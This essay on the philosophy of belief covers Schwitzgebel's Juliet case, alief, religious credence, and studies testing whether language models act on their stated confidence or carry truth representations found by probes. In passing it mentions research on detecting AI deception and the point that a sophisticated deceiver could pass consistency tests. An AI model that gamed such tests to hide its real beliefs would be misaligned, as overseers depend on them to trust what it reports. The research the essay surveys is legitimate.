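In Schwitzgebel's original version of the Juliet case, Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence critically and argues, sincerely and often, that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of each term, the Black students never look bright to her. A good comment from a Black student surprises her more than one from a white or Asian student, although her Black students make good comments just as often. Her bias affects her grading, and when she helps choose an office manager, a Black applicant has to do more to convince her. Juliet may know all this and try to correct it, but she can't watch herself all the time.

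Schwitzgebel considers Juliet an in-between case. He compares her to a computer that is stable except just after printing. Its owner can call it stable when his son wants to play games and unstable when a friend needs to print her dissertation, but to describe it carefully, he has to say when it crashes. Similarly, someone predicting which side Juliet will take in a debate can say that she believes in equality, while a Black student warning another about her course can say that she doesn't.

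Being in between is different from having a middling degree of belief. In Schwitzgebel's 2008 draft of the paper, Juliet may be extremely confident that the races are equal and willing to bet on it at long odds. Rowbottom proposes in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* that degrees of belief can change with context, so Juliet might be confident in a debate and much less confident in front of a class. Schwitzgebel objects that she can react both ways at once, for instance when she undervalues a Black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. He also thinks Rowbottom's view doesn't determine what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else.

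Schwitzgebel rejects the idea that Juliet believes both in equality and in its opposite, because he thinks this claim only causes confusion once we have described how she reacts in each situation. A critic could similarly object that calling her "in between" may add nothing to that description. The label doesn't explain why her arguments go one way and her first impressions the other, whereas two separately stored beliefs, of the kind that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose, might. Still, a listener can learn from the label not to predict Juliet's grading from her opinions.

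Gendler's approach implies that Juliet does believe in equality, and that her biased reactions come from a more primitive state, which Gendler calls alief. An alief is a cluster of associated thoughts, feelings and impulses to act, triggered by something in a person's surroundings or mind. Visitors who tremble on the glass bridge believe that it is safe, but the view through the floor triggers fear and an impulse to retreat. Unlike a belief, which leads to action by combining with a desire, an alief prompts a response directly. If Gendler is right, an observer who asks what aim the trembling serves will look for a belief that the visitors don't have.

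Her best evidence comes from experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin. People watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide". They were still reluctant to eat sugar from the second bottle. People also hesitated in a later version, where one label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They could hardly have thought that bottle held cyanide, since they had seen the sugar go in and the label read "not sodium cyanide".

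Juliet is harder to explain this way. Gendler argues that beliefs respond to evidence and aliefs don't, but Schwitzgebel thinks this contrast is too sharp. People who start parking in a new place soon walk there without thinking, so habits do respond to evidence. And he suspects that many liberals would be slow to change their minds about racial equality if good evidence against it appeared. Juliet's biased reactions also include judgments about particular people, such as which applicant is most capable, and these resemble beliefs much more than a shudder does.

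In *Resisting Aliefs*, Kwong (2012) argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's examples. In one of them, people don't want to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces. They may believe the fudge is perfectly good but dislike eating things that look disgusting. *Alief or belief?* takes the middle position that the right explanation depends on the case. Schwitzgebel would partly agree, since he accepts that the man trembling on a glass floor believes it will hold him. The man's fear changes few of his other dispositions, unlike Juliet's bias, which affects a large part of hers.

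The philosopher David Hunter judges what people like Juliet believe by their conduct. As Schwitzgebel describes Hunter's view, to believe a proposition is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would achieve your goals if it were true. Juliet mostly treats people as if the races were unequal, so on this view she believes they are. She rejects the belief but still has it, just as a smoker can want a cigarette and disapprove of wanting it. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* also opposes the view that people in such conflicts believe what they say. It argues that belief cannot be tied by its nature to both speech and action, because what people say sometimes conflicts with what they do.

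This verdict gives Juliet's students the information they most need, but anyone who defends it has to explain why her arguments don't count as conduct. She defends equality in public, reacts with shock to openly racist remarks and sometimes makes an effort to read Black students' comments generously. If these things count, her conduct is mixed, and she seems to be an in-between case by Hunter's own definition. Glüer and Wikforss similarly conclude that an account of belief should include belief's role in theoretical reasoning.

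Schwitzgebel also gives much weight to how people act. If he had to choose, he would say that Juliet holds the racist belief rather than the egalitarian one. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he argues that judging belief by how people act and react overall encourages them to examine themselves. That is a reason to use the word "belief" this way, but someone who only wants to predict Juliet's behaviour doesn't need it.

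### What people assume about God in a story

Juliet is fictional, but psychologists have found similar gaps in real people. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, compared what university students said about God with what they assumed when following a story. How people remember a story can reveal what they rely on when nobody is asking for their opinions, although remembering is not much of an action.

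In the first study, 18 students answered a questionnaire using their own concept of God. All but one said that God knows everything, and all but one said that God can carry out several mental activities at once. None of the 16 who answered a question about location said that God is in one place at a time.

The students also listened to eight stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy swimming in a river traps his leg between two rocks and prays. God is answering another prayer elsewhere, but "before long" pushes a rock aside. After each story, the students had about two seconds per item to say whether the story had included that piece of information. Of the 66 items, 44 were about basic facts. The other 22, for which the correct answer was always "no", suggested that God has human characteristics, as in "God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy". The story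 doesn't say this, and a God without limits could have answered both prayers at once.

The students got 86.2 per cent of the basic facts right but only 38.8 per cent of the 22 items about God. On average, they wrongly accepted more than 13 of those items.

The wording of the stories might have misled the first group. To test this, Barrett and Keil gave 15 other students the same stories about Uncomp, an imaginary supercomputer with sensors all over the world that could do many things at once. These students got 49.1 per cent of the corresponding items right. Another 15 heard the stories about God after answering questions about God's powers, and they scored 47.3 per cent. Both groups did somewhat better than the first but still made many mistakes.

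In a second study, 81 students had the stories in front of them and no time limit, so poor memory could not explain their errors. Barrett and Keil divided each student's accuracy on the items about God by the student's accuracy on the basic facts. A score of 1 would mean the student did equally well on both.

| Main character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Superman | 0.46 |
| God, after an instruction to think of God as radically different from a human | 0.56 |
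| God, with no special instruction | 0.62 |
| God, after the students had rated God's powers | 0.77 |
| Three invented beings with powers like God's, which the students could look up | 0.93 |

The score for the invented beings was significantly higher than each of the other scores. The students could therefore keep a character free of human limits, at least when they had plenty of time and a written description of its powers. Those who had rated God's powers could also consult their ratings, and on average they had agreed with 80 per cent of the relevant statements, but they applied those statements less consistently.

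Finally, 13 students rewrote four of the stories in their own words. Of the 52 versions, 26 added human characteristics. In a story about God listening to birds beside an airport, for example, one student wrote that a jet was so loud that God couldn't hear them. Only two versions added something to make clear that God has no such limits.

Not every error shows that a student thought of God as limited. The correct answer to "God heard the woman's prayer and helped her" was also "no", because the story said only that God responded. A student who thinks that God hears all prayers at once could easily have said "yes". *Anthropomorphism in God Concepts* (Westh, 2006) argues that the experiments do not support the conclusions people have drawn from them. The rewritten stories are harder to dismiss, because the students added the limits without prompting.

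Many participants in Barrett and Keil's first study were atheists or agnostics, and the questionnaire asked everyone to answer as if God exists. An atheist who said that God knows everything was describing an idea of God without believing it. Barrett and Keil found no obvious difference between theists and others, which suggests that the results are mostly about how people imagine God and less about whether believers act on their faith.

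### Slow answers about science

Something similar happens with facts that nearly all educated people accept. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked what happens to people's early theories of nature when they learn scientific ones. In their 2012 study, which Scientific American described, the researchers measured how quickly and accurately 150 college students judged 200 statements. Early intuition and science agree on half of the statements, such as that the moon goes round the Earth, and conflict on the rest, such as that the Earth goes round the sun. The topics included astronomy, evolution, genetics, physiology and waves.

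The students were slower and less accurate when science and intuition conflicted. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young give the example that people take longer to confirm that bubbles have weight than that bricks do, and make more mistakes. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that scientific knowledge suppresses earlier intuitions but does not replace them. Barlev (2015), in *Core intuitions about persons co-exist and interfere with acquired Christian beliefs*, reached a similar conclusion about people's beliefs about God from three sentence-verification experiments. Sentence verification avoids the problem of deciding what counts as a mistake about a story.

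A slow correct answer is weak evidence against belief. A student who hesitates before saying that the Earth orbits the sun may still rely on that fact in all her astronomy work. Her delay suggests that another idea is competing with the right answer, but it doesn't show whether she believes that idea, has an alief (an automatic response that can conflict with belief), or only remembers how the sky looks. Similarly, someone who takes longer to confirm that Canberra is the capital of Australia than that Paris is the capital of France may have briefly thought of Sydney without believing that it is the capital.

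### Van Leeuwen's marks of factual belief

An essay on the website Edge compares Christians' belief that God knows everything with their belief that there is a table in their living room. They walk round the table, put dishes on it and consider its size when they invite guests. Their belief about God affects what they say when someone asks, but they may still try to hide things from God. The essay explains this with the anthropologist Dan Sperber's distinction between intuitive beliefs, which people use freely in everyday life, and reflective beliefs, which they hold because of some other belief, for example that a person they trust says it is true.

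The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen makes the distinction differently. In *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014), he argues that people's attitude to religious doctrines often differs from their attitude to ordinary matters of fact, although they call both "belief". He calls the ordinary attitude factual belief and gives three marks of it, which can be applied to Paris as follows.

1. Factual belief guides action in every practical setting. Someone who factually believes that Paris is the capital will rely on this at work, on holiday and at the embassy, and not only in a geography lesson. It need not show at every moment, since she also needs an aim to which the fact is relevant.
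2. Factual belief governs other attitudes, by supplying the background for what people infer and imagine. If she daydreams about living in the French capital, she will picture Paris. The influence does not run equally in the other direction. She can imagine for an hour that the capital is Lyon, as a novelist might, and still send her passport application to Paris.
3. Factual belief is vulnerable to evidence. If she learns that the government has moved to Lyon, she will stop believing that Paris is the capital, whether or not she wants to.

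Van Leeuwen thinks religious credence typically lacks these features. It guides people mainly in certain settings, such as worship, forms much less of the background to their other thinking, and can survive contrary evidence. Barrett and Keil's results appear to fit this description, because what the students said about God's powers did not govern how they understood the stories.

Neil Levy replied in *Religious Beliefs Are Factual Beliefs* (2017) that ordinary factual beliefs also have more influence in some contexts than in others. He attributes the variation to how intuitive an idea is and how easily people can process it. A being that attends to everything at once is hard to keep in mind, so people following a story may imagine something more like a person instead. Shtulman and Valcarcel's students had a similar difficulty with science, but it would be odd to conclude that they did not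 factually believe the Earth goes round the sun.

Van Leeuwen replied in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation* (2017) that Levy had misunderstood what he meant by factual belief, and that Levy's theory did not fit much of the research on the psychology of religion. He compares the religious believer in Levy's theory to a physicist who accepts a theory but finds it hard to think with. In his own theory, the believer is more like a child in a playground, who enters a make-believe world in one setting and leaves it in another while always keeping track of the real one.

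Barrett and Keil's experiments don't decide between Levy and Van Leeuwen. Students did better with three invented beings than with God, although the beings' powers were just as strange, so difficulty alone does not explain the difference. But the students had no earlier picture of the beings to get in the way, so the result doesn't clearly support Van Leeuwen either. Testing religious claims that are easy to picture would help. If people stopped relying on those too when they left a place of worship, that would favour Van Leeuwen, and if they stopped relying only on the difficult ones, it would favour Levy.

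Levy's explanation would not account for someone who says in class that Paris is the capital of France but repeatedly ignores that fact when she needs the embassy, because the fact is neither counterintuitive nor hard to apply. If none of the usual excuses fits, she probably lacks a factual belief that Paris is the capital.

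## Checking whether language models act on what they say

A traveller who says that Paris is the capital of France and then goes to Lyon to find her embassy has acted against her words. A language model that only converses can't do this. If it says that the embassy is in Paris and later recommends the train to Lyon, it has produced two conflicting pieces of text, and neither is clearly the action that reveals what it believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe this as the lack of a strong distinction between action and communication. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) makes a similar point about tests that only ask questions, where the model's answer is both its stated belief and the thing researchers score, so there is no separate action to compare it with.

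Tools partly separate what a model does from what it says. A model that can search the web, run code or book a train still only produces text, but another program carries out the instruction, and the result can cost somebody money. Bets and medical decisions in an experiment are a weaker substitute for action because no money or patient depends on them, but they still make the model choose between options with different stated consequences.

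As with people, interpreting a model's choice depends on knowing its aim. Smith and colleagues point out that observers can usually assume an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, but researchers disagree about which drives, if any, a language model has. An experimenter can tell the model what to aim for, but it may not adopt that aim.

### Betting against a stated forecast

Suppose a betting market gives a fair coin a 25 per cent chance of landing heads and pays out at those odds. Heads is underpriced, so a bettor who wants to maximise her expected winnings should stake all of her $100 on it. If her utility is logarithmic, so that each extra dollar matters less the more she has, she should stake about $33.

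In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) used this bet to check that seven models could do the task. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash bet the ideal amount every time, and only the small model Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side. The researchers then took 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and measured each model's confidence that each event would happen. Separately, they showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet according to its own beliefs.

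Each model bet on the side favoured by its measured confidence in at most 79 per cent of cases, and the GPT models often bet on the other side more than half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the ideal than betting nothing would have been. But the bets were not random, since the sides that a model chose under the two utility functions had a correlation of about 0.9.

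Some of this mismatch may come from how Pal and colleagues measured confidence. For one measure, they told the model to answer "T" if it thought the event would happen and "F" if it didn't, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two letters. But a forecaster who thinks an event is 60 per cent likely should answer "T" every time, so this measure could put her confidence near 100 per cent. If the market's figure were 75 per cent, she would be right to bet against the event, but the experiment would count her as contradicting herself.

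The other measure was a probability that the model wrote down after analysing the question. This avoids the problem with "T" and "F", but models often bet against these numbers too. The betting prompt included an instruction to form a new estimate after seeing the market's figure. Moving only part of the way towards that figure would not change which side a model bet on, but if its first estimate was already close to the market's, the new one could easily fall on the other side.

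### Searching for an answer and defending it

Pal and colleagues also tested the models on trivia questions, which are more like the question about Paris because they have settled answers. They measured the models' confidence in their answers to 400 questions, then asked the questions again in a separate conversation. This time they gave the models a search tool, told them it gave reliably correct answers, and instructed them to use it only if unsure.

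A model that searches when it is 90 per cent confident may need very high confidence to answer without searching. The researchers therefore checked only whether each model searched less often as its confidence rose, without setting a level below which it should search. A score of 1 meant a perfectly steady decline, and 0 meant no overall relation. Most scores were positive but well below 1. Mistral Small scored about 0 when it reported its confidence in words, as did Llama 3.1 8B when the researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities of its possible answers.

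In a third experiment, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models kept those answers. A consistent model should defend the answers it is confident in more often than the rest. On the same scale, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama scored 0.04, but this rose to 0.59 when the researchers measured its confidence by asking each question 100 times and counting how often it gave the same answer. Llama's behaviour when challenged was the same in both calculations, so the low score must be due in large part to how confidence was measured.

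Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between confidence and action. Their measures may miss the confidence that guides the model's choices, or the model may have no fixed confidence to guide them. They suspect both are partly true. The results for Llama support the first explanation but don't rule out the second.

Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its success rate, also doesn't predict the gap. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. Across the experiments, consistency between confidence and action had an average correlation of only 0.17 with calibration, and 0.51 with performance on the task. Seven models are too few to estimate either figure precisely, but good calibration does not guarantee that a model will act on its confidence.

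Two newer papers seem to disagree about how closely confidence and action are linked. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models can often describe their uncertainty accurately but act as though mistakes carry almost no penalty, even when the penalties are severe. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that stated confidence predicts a model's behaviour better than it predicts whether the answer is true. Both could be right, because a model might commit more readily to answers it is more confident in and still ignore the penalty for a mistake. Its confidence would then guide its choices without serving the aim the experimenter had set.

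### Two conditions for a stated probability

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a test that does not require knowing the model's preferences. They assume that it has some preferences about what to do if a patient is ill or healthy, and that it tends to choose what it prefers, with some randomness. They also assume that these preferences do not depend on other details of the patient's record. Without this last assumption, any set of decisions would count as rational, and could be explained without supposing that the model believed anything about the illness.

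If a stated probability is the belief behind the model's decisions, it must meet two conditions. First, it must contain everything the model has picked up about the illness that affects its decisions. Once we know the stated probability, learning the decision should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is ill:

Pr(ill given the stated probability and the decision) = Pr(ill given the stated probability)

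Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, of whom 20 are ill, and clears the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. Illness is more common among the patients it diagnoses, although it gave every patient the same probability, so it must have used information that the stated probabilities left out.

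Second, the stated probability must guide the model's actions. As that probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards those that make more sense if the patient is ill. The shift can be gradual, and a cautious model can start diagnosing at a higher probability than a bold one.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks. Two used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used cases generated from an expert's models of fever and crying in children. For each task they took 200 cases and repeated the questions five times. The model stated a probability in one conversation and made a decision in another, so that it could not match its decision to a number it had just written. It could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

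All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, but often not by much. To measure how badly they failed, the researchers predicted the patient's true state from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the error by an average of about 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, 6 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15 per cent for Llama. Only the reductions for Llama and for GPT-5 with high reasoning were clearly above zero.

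The models did better on the second condition. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose. In six more, the results were compatible with choices that never shifted the wrong way, though the evidence for a steady shift was weaker. The only clear failure was Llama on the fever task.

A model may fail the first condition because it rounded its estimates, not because it is hiding something. For example, it might estimate about 27 per cent for one patient and 33 per cent for another, but report 30 per cent for both. If it then diagnoses only the second patient, its decisions reveal a difference that the rounding removed. Random variation between conversations could have a similar effect, because the stated number and the decision would each reflect the same belief imperfectly.

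If a model met both conditions, its behaviour on these cases could have come from a roughly rational agent who believed the stated probabilities. This would not prove belief either, because, as Yamin and colleagues note, a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

The researchers also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. If a model estimates that half of a group of patients smoke, and gives smokers a 40 per cent chance of disease and non-smokers 20 per cent, it should give the whole group 30 per cent. The models typically made much larger errors than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here. So a stated probability can be a useful guide to a model's decisions even when it is inconsistent with the model's other probabilities.

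### Inferring one belief from many answers

If every answer is an imperfect sign of a belief, it makes sense to collect many answers and look for what they have in common. Smolin and Wilder used a five-step method to do this with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

1. They collected 500 cases in each of three domains. The model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or whether one condition in a social science experiment had produced a higher average result than the other.
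2. They gave the model 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely the proposition was, as a number, as one of five ranges and on a five-point scale. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
3. They assumed that a single hidden number, *z*, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. It runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief. For example, *z* might be 0.2 for one patient and 0.7 for another.
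4. They used most of the cases to estimate how *z* affects each kind of answer. The average stated probability had to equal *z*, and the chance of a "yes" decision had to rise with it.
5. They tested the result on new cases. For each one, they estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. Then they did the reverse.

For the decisions, they used this formula:

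logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*), with β greater than 0

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so it is 0 for a probability of 50 per cent and rises as the probability does. β determines how sharply the model switches from "no" to "yes", and α and β together determine where it switches. Each kind of decision has its own α and β, which stay the same across cases. Only *z* changes with the patient, so the method can succeed only if one number captures most of what the model's answers to a case have in common.

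The predictions worked well for the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder measured success partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ordering 1. Capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Neither adding a second hidden number nor allowing more complicated relationships between *z* and the answers noticeably improved the predictions.

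These predictions used earlier examples of the same kinds of decision, so Smolin and Wilder also tried harder tests. Twelve of the decision prompts came in three framings. Some told the model to say "yes" above a certain probability, some told it how bad each kind of mistake was, and some offered it a bet. The researchers fitted their formula to two framings and predicted answers in the third. They then did the same with domains, and with framing and domain changed together. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate, explaining about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in their answers. Accuracy fell much further for weaker models.

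Asking a capable model for a single probability may be enough to measure its degree of belief, without using all 16 prompts. For the best models, the stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other available answers combined, measured as improvement over guessing. For instance, if the full set achieved a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would exceed 0.86. For weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer substitute.

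### When a model refuses a good bet

In one of the bets, the model wins *r* points if the patient has kidney disease and loses one point if he doesn't. If *p* is the probability of disease, the expected gain is:

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) = *p*(*r* + 1) − 1

This is above zero when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). The study used four values of *r*:

| Points won if the patient is ill | Probability above which the bet is worth taking | Expected gain if the probability is 60% | Expected gain if the probability is 15% |
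|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 0.8 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 20% | 2 | −0.25 |
| 9 | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 19 | 5% | 11 | 2 |

A model that states 60 per cent and refuses the first bet therefore turns down an expected gain of 0.8 points. If it aims to win as many points as possible on average, its choice conflicts with its stated belief.

But its refusals may still follow a regular pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is equally likely to accept or refuse this bet when its hidden degree of belief, *z*, is 0.7, and that β is 4. The formula then gives it about a 15 per cent chance of accepting when *z* is 0.6 and about a 90 per cent chance when *z* is 0.8. An observer who knew this could infer a good deal about the model's belief from its choices, even though it generally needs much better odds than the payoffs justify before it accepts. Its refusals would count against a coherent belief if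 they had no stable relation to *z*, for example if it were as likely to refuse at 0.8 as at 0.6.

Smolin and Wilder estimate the switching point from one set of cases and use it to predict the model's choices in others, because almost any refusal could be excused if the observer chose the switching point afterwards. If the model's choices were erratic, those predictions would fail.

Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to say "yes" in the other two framings, even when all three called for the same decision. For example, the bet that pays two points, an instruction to screen above 33.3 per cent, and a statement that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient all have the same break-even point. Risk aversion could explain the higher standard for bets. Or the model may have a rough estimate of which patients are more likely to be ill but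 not convert it correctly into the scale the prompt uses. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose switching points came closest to the instructed ones.

These findings make the gap reported by Pal and colleagues weaker evidence against the idea that models have beliefs. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the ideal bet for the confidence they had measured, but a hidden degree of belief could still predict many of the bets that differ from the ideal. They also tested older models. But the two studies used different questions, so we can't tell from them alone how much smaller the gap would be with better models.

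### Does the belief belong to the model, the conversation or a persona?

If a model estimates a patient's chance of kidney disease at 20 per cent in one conversation and 40 per cent in another, it is unclear what "the model" refers to in "the model believes". It could mean the trained network, which is the same in both conversations, or the model as it runs in one conversation, with that conversation's text as input. It could also mean a persona, a character the model adopts, such as a helpful assistant or a cautious doctor.

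Smolin and Wilder compared the first two possibilities using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They took 30 cases from each domain and had each model reason about each case five times, without telling it to settle on a probability. They then continued each piece of reasoning five separate times, asking for a probability each time. This produced 750 answers per model in each domain.

A model's answers to a case typically varied less when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning. Which piece of reasoning the model had written typically accounted for about half of the variation. In a related experiment, the researchers inferred the degree of belief from one set of answers and used it to predict others. Predictions were generally better when both sets followed the same reasoning, sometimes by a large margin. Answers that followed different reasoning about the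 same case still had some predictive value, so conversations with the same model have a good deal in common.

This creates a problem for experiments that ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. The model may reach different conclusions in the two conversations, so its answers may conflict even if it is consistent within each one. If both questions are asked in the same conversation, the model can instead make its decision fit the probability it has just written. Branching avoids both problems by giving the two answers the same reasoning without letting either influence the other.

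A model's confidence can also change during a conversation. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that several leading models became more overconfident about succeeding as they worked through multi-step tasks. The probability a model states at the beginning may therefore differ from the one that would explain a later action.

The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to the systems people converse with. He argues that the best candidate for what holds them is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. The branching results fit this view for questions that need deliberation. A blog reply, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of conversations and leaves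 out experience. The objection matters if we are asking whether anyone is there to hold the belief, but much less if we only want to know which conversations will produce similar answers.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider the entity in a single conversation a strong candidate too, because the model's processing links earlier and later parts of the text in a way that resembles psychological continuity. They also defend two alternatives, one that identifies the mind with a persona in a particular conversation and another that identifies it with a persona the model can adopt in many conversations.

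The branching experiment did not compare personas, but a similar one could have a model assess the same patients as a cautious doctor and as a bold one. If the two personas gave the same probabilities but made different decisions, they would seem to share beliefs and differ in their aims. If their probabilities also differed, and each persona's answers stayed similar across conversations, that would be a reason to attribute the beliefs to the personas.

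If a model relies on the fact that Paris is the capital of France in nearly every conversation and persona, we can say that the model believes it. Attributing the belief to each conversation or persona instead would make little practical difference. But when the model's estimate of a patient's risk varies between conversations, saying that "the model believes" he has a 30 per cent chance of disease may only describe an average.

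### Uncertain questions and settled facts

The work on degrees of belief mostly uses questions whose answers the model must estimate, such as whether a patient is ill. The estimates vary from case to case, so researchers can check whether the model's decisions vary with them. A capable model would presumably give Paris a probability close to 100 per cent every time. Researchers would then have almost no variation to study, and seeing the model take a bet on Paris would add little to seeing it say "Paris".

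A test of settled facts could instead use capital cities, from famous to obscure. The model would state how confident it is about each capital and later, in a separate task, book travel to an embassy in that country, with the option of paying a small fee to look up the city. If it booked directly when its confidence was high and paid to look up the city when its confidence was low, its confidence would be guiding its actions. If it looked up Paris despite high confidence, that would be weak evidence against belief, because a careful agent may verify what it already believes before spending a client's money.

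A sceptic can accept all these predictions and still deny that models believe anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, describes an audience member raising a similar objection. The speaker replied that it is also unclear what people believe and whether their beliefs are consistent. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfect consistency from models, but it gives no reason to think that models have beliefs.

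The sceptic could also point to a simple medical calculator that adds up a patient's risk factors into a score and recommends screening if the score is high enough. That single score predicts all its decisions perfectly, but few people would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill, since we can already work out what it will do from its formula.

Unlike the calculator, capable models can handle a new framing or an unfamiliar kind of case without a new formula. On an interpretationist view, this is a good reason to attribute beliefs to them. It is weaker evidence that they use those beliefs as freely as people do, because all 16 prompts about a patient concern the same proposition, and every decision is a yes-or-no choice that depends directly on it. A broader test would check whether the same hidden number predicts which painkiller the model recommends when the prompt does not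 mention kidneys, since some common painkillers can harm people with kidney disease.

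## Looking for belief inside a language model

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief entirely from its answers. An investigator who can see the model's internal activity can also look for what produces those answers. The representational account requires such a test because it treats answers only as effects of a belief. On the dispositional account, internal findings are indirect evidence. They might help predict what a model will do in untested situations, but a model that met all of Schwitzgebel's conditions would have the belief\* even if nobody found anything inside it that corresponded to the fact about Paris.

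Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that many accounts of belief do not require internal representations. They recommend looking for them anyway, because a model's behaviour is limited and nobody can pay it to forecast honestly. An investigator can, however, see and change any number inside the model and restart it from exactly the same state. Smolin and Wilder's later success suggests that Herrmann and Levinstein were too pessimistic about behaviour, but their point about access still holds for models whose developers have released them in full.

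In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that there is reason to expect something like belief inside a language model, because keeping track of what is true might help it predict words. Their argument resembles van Dijk and colleagues' reply to Shanahan. They say experiments have to settle whether models actually keep track of what is true.

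### How a probe works

A language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, then revises the list in a series of steps called layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. In models of this kind, information passes only from earlier words to later ones, so researchers usually examine the list for the last word or the full stop, which can contain information about the whole statement.

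A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these lists. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built one from sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y", with one true and one false sentence for each city. Their simplest method has three steps.

1. Run every sentence through the model and record the list of numbers at one layer.
2. Subtract the average list for false sentences from the average list for true ones. The result, θ, is the direction in which true statements differ from false ones.
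3. For a new statement with list *h*, calculate how far it lies in that direction from *m*, the average of all the training sentences:

reading = σ(θ · (*h* − *m*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers, averaging (3, 2) for true sentences and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 1) and *m* is (2, 1.5). If the list for "The city of Paris is in France" is (2.5, 2), subtracting *m* leaves (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying this by θ and adding the results gives 1.5, which σ turns into a reading of 0.82, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

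Researchers choose θ to separate sentences they have labelled true from those they have labelled false. Nothing in this procedure makes the readings match the model's own confidence, so the 0.82 is not the model's degree of belief.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes create the pattern they find by replacing everything Llama 3.1 8B had learned with random numbers. They scored four kinds of probe by how often each one ranked a true statement about animals above a false one. On this measure, called AUROC, guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random model and 1.0 on the trained one, so the pattern came from the model's training.

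### The first truth probes

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published one of the first such studies in 2023. They used about 6,000 statements on six subjects, including cities, animals and companies. Their probes were small neural networks, which are more complicated than linear probes. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had not just learned facts about one subject. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the work with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and added statements about capitals. Their probes were right about 97 per cent of the time on capitals and between 69 and 88 per cent on the other subjects. The result for capitals is partly inflated because those statements overlapped heavily with the statements about cities.

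Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probe's readings for the two sentences, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + (the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻)²

The first part rewards readings that add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues often reached accuracies above 80 per cent, slightly higher than the accuracy of the models' own answers. Accuracy was 62.1 per cent on GPT-J, the only model they tested that works like today's chatbots.

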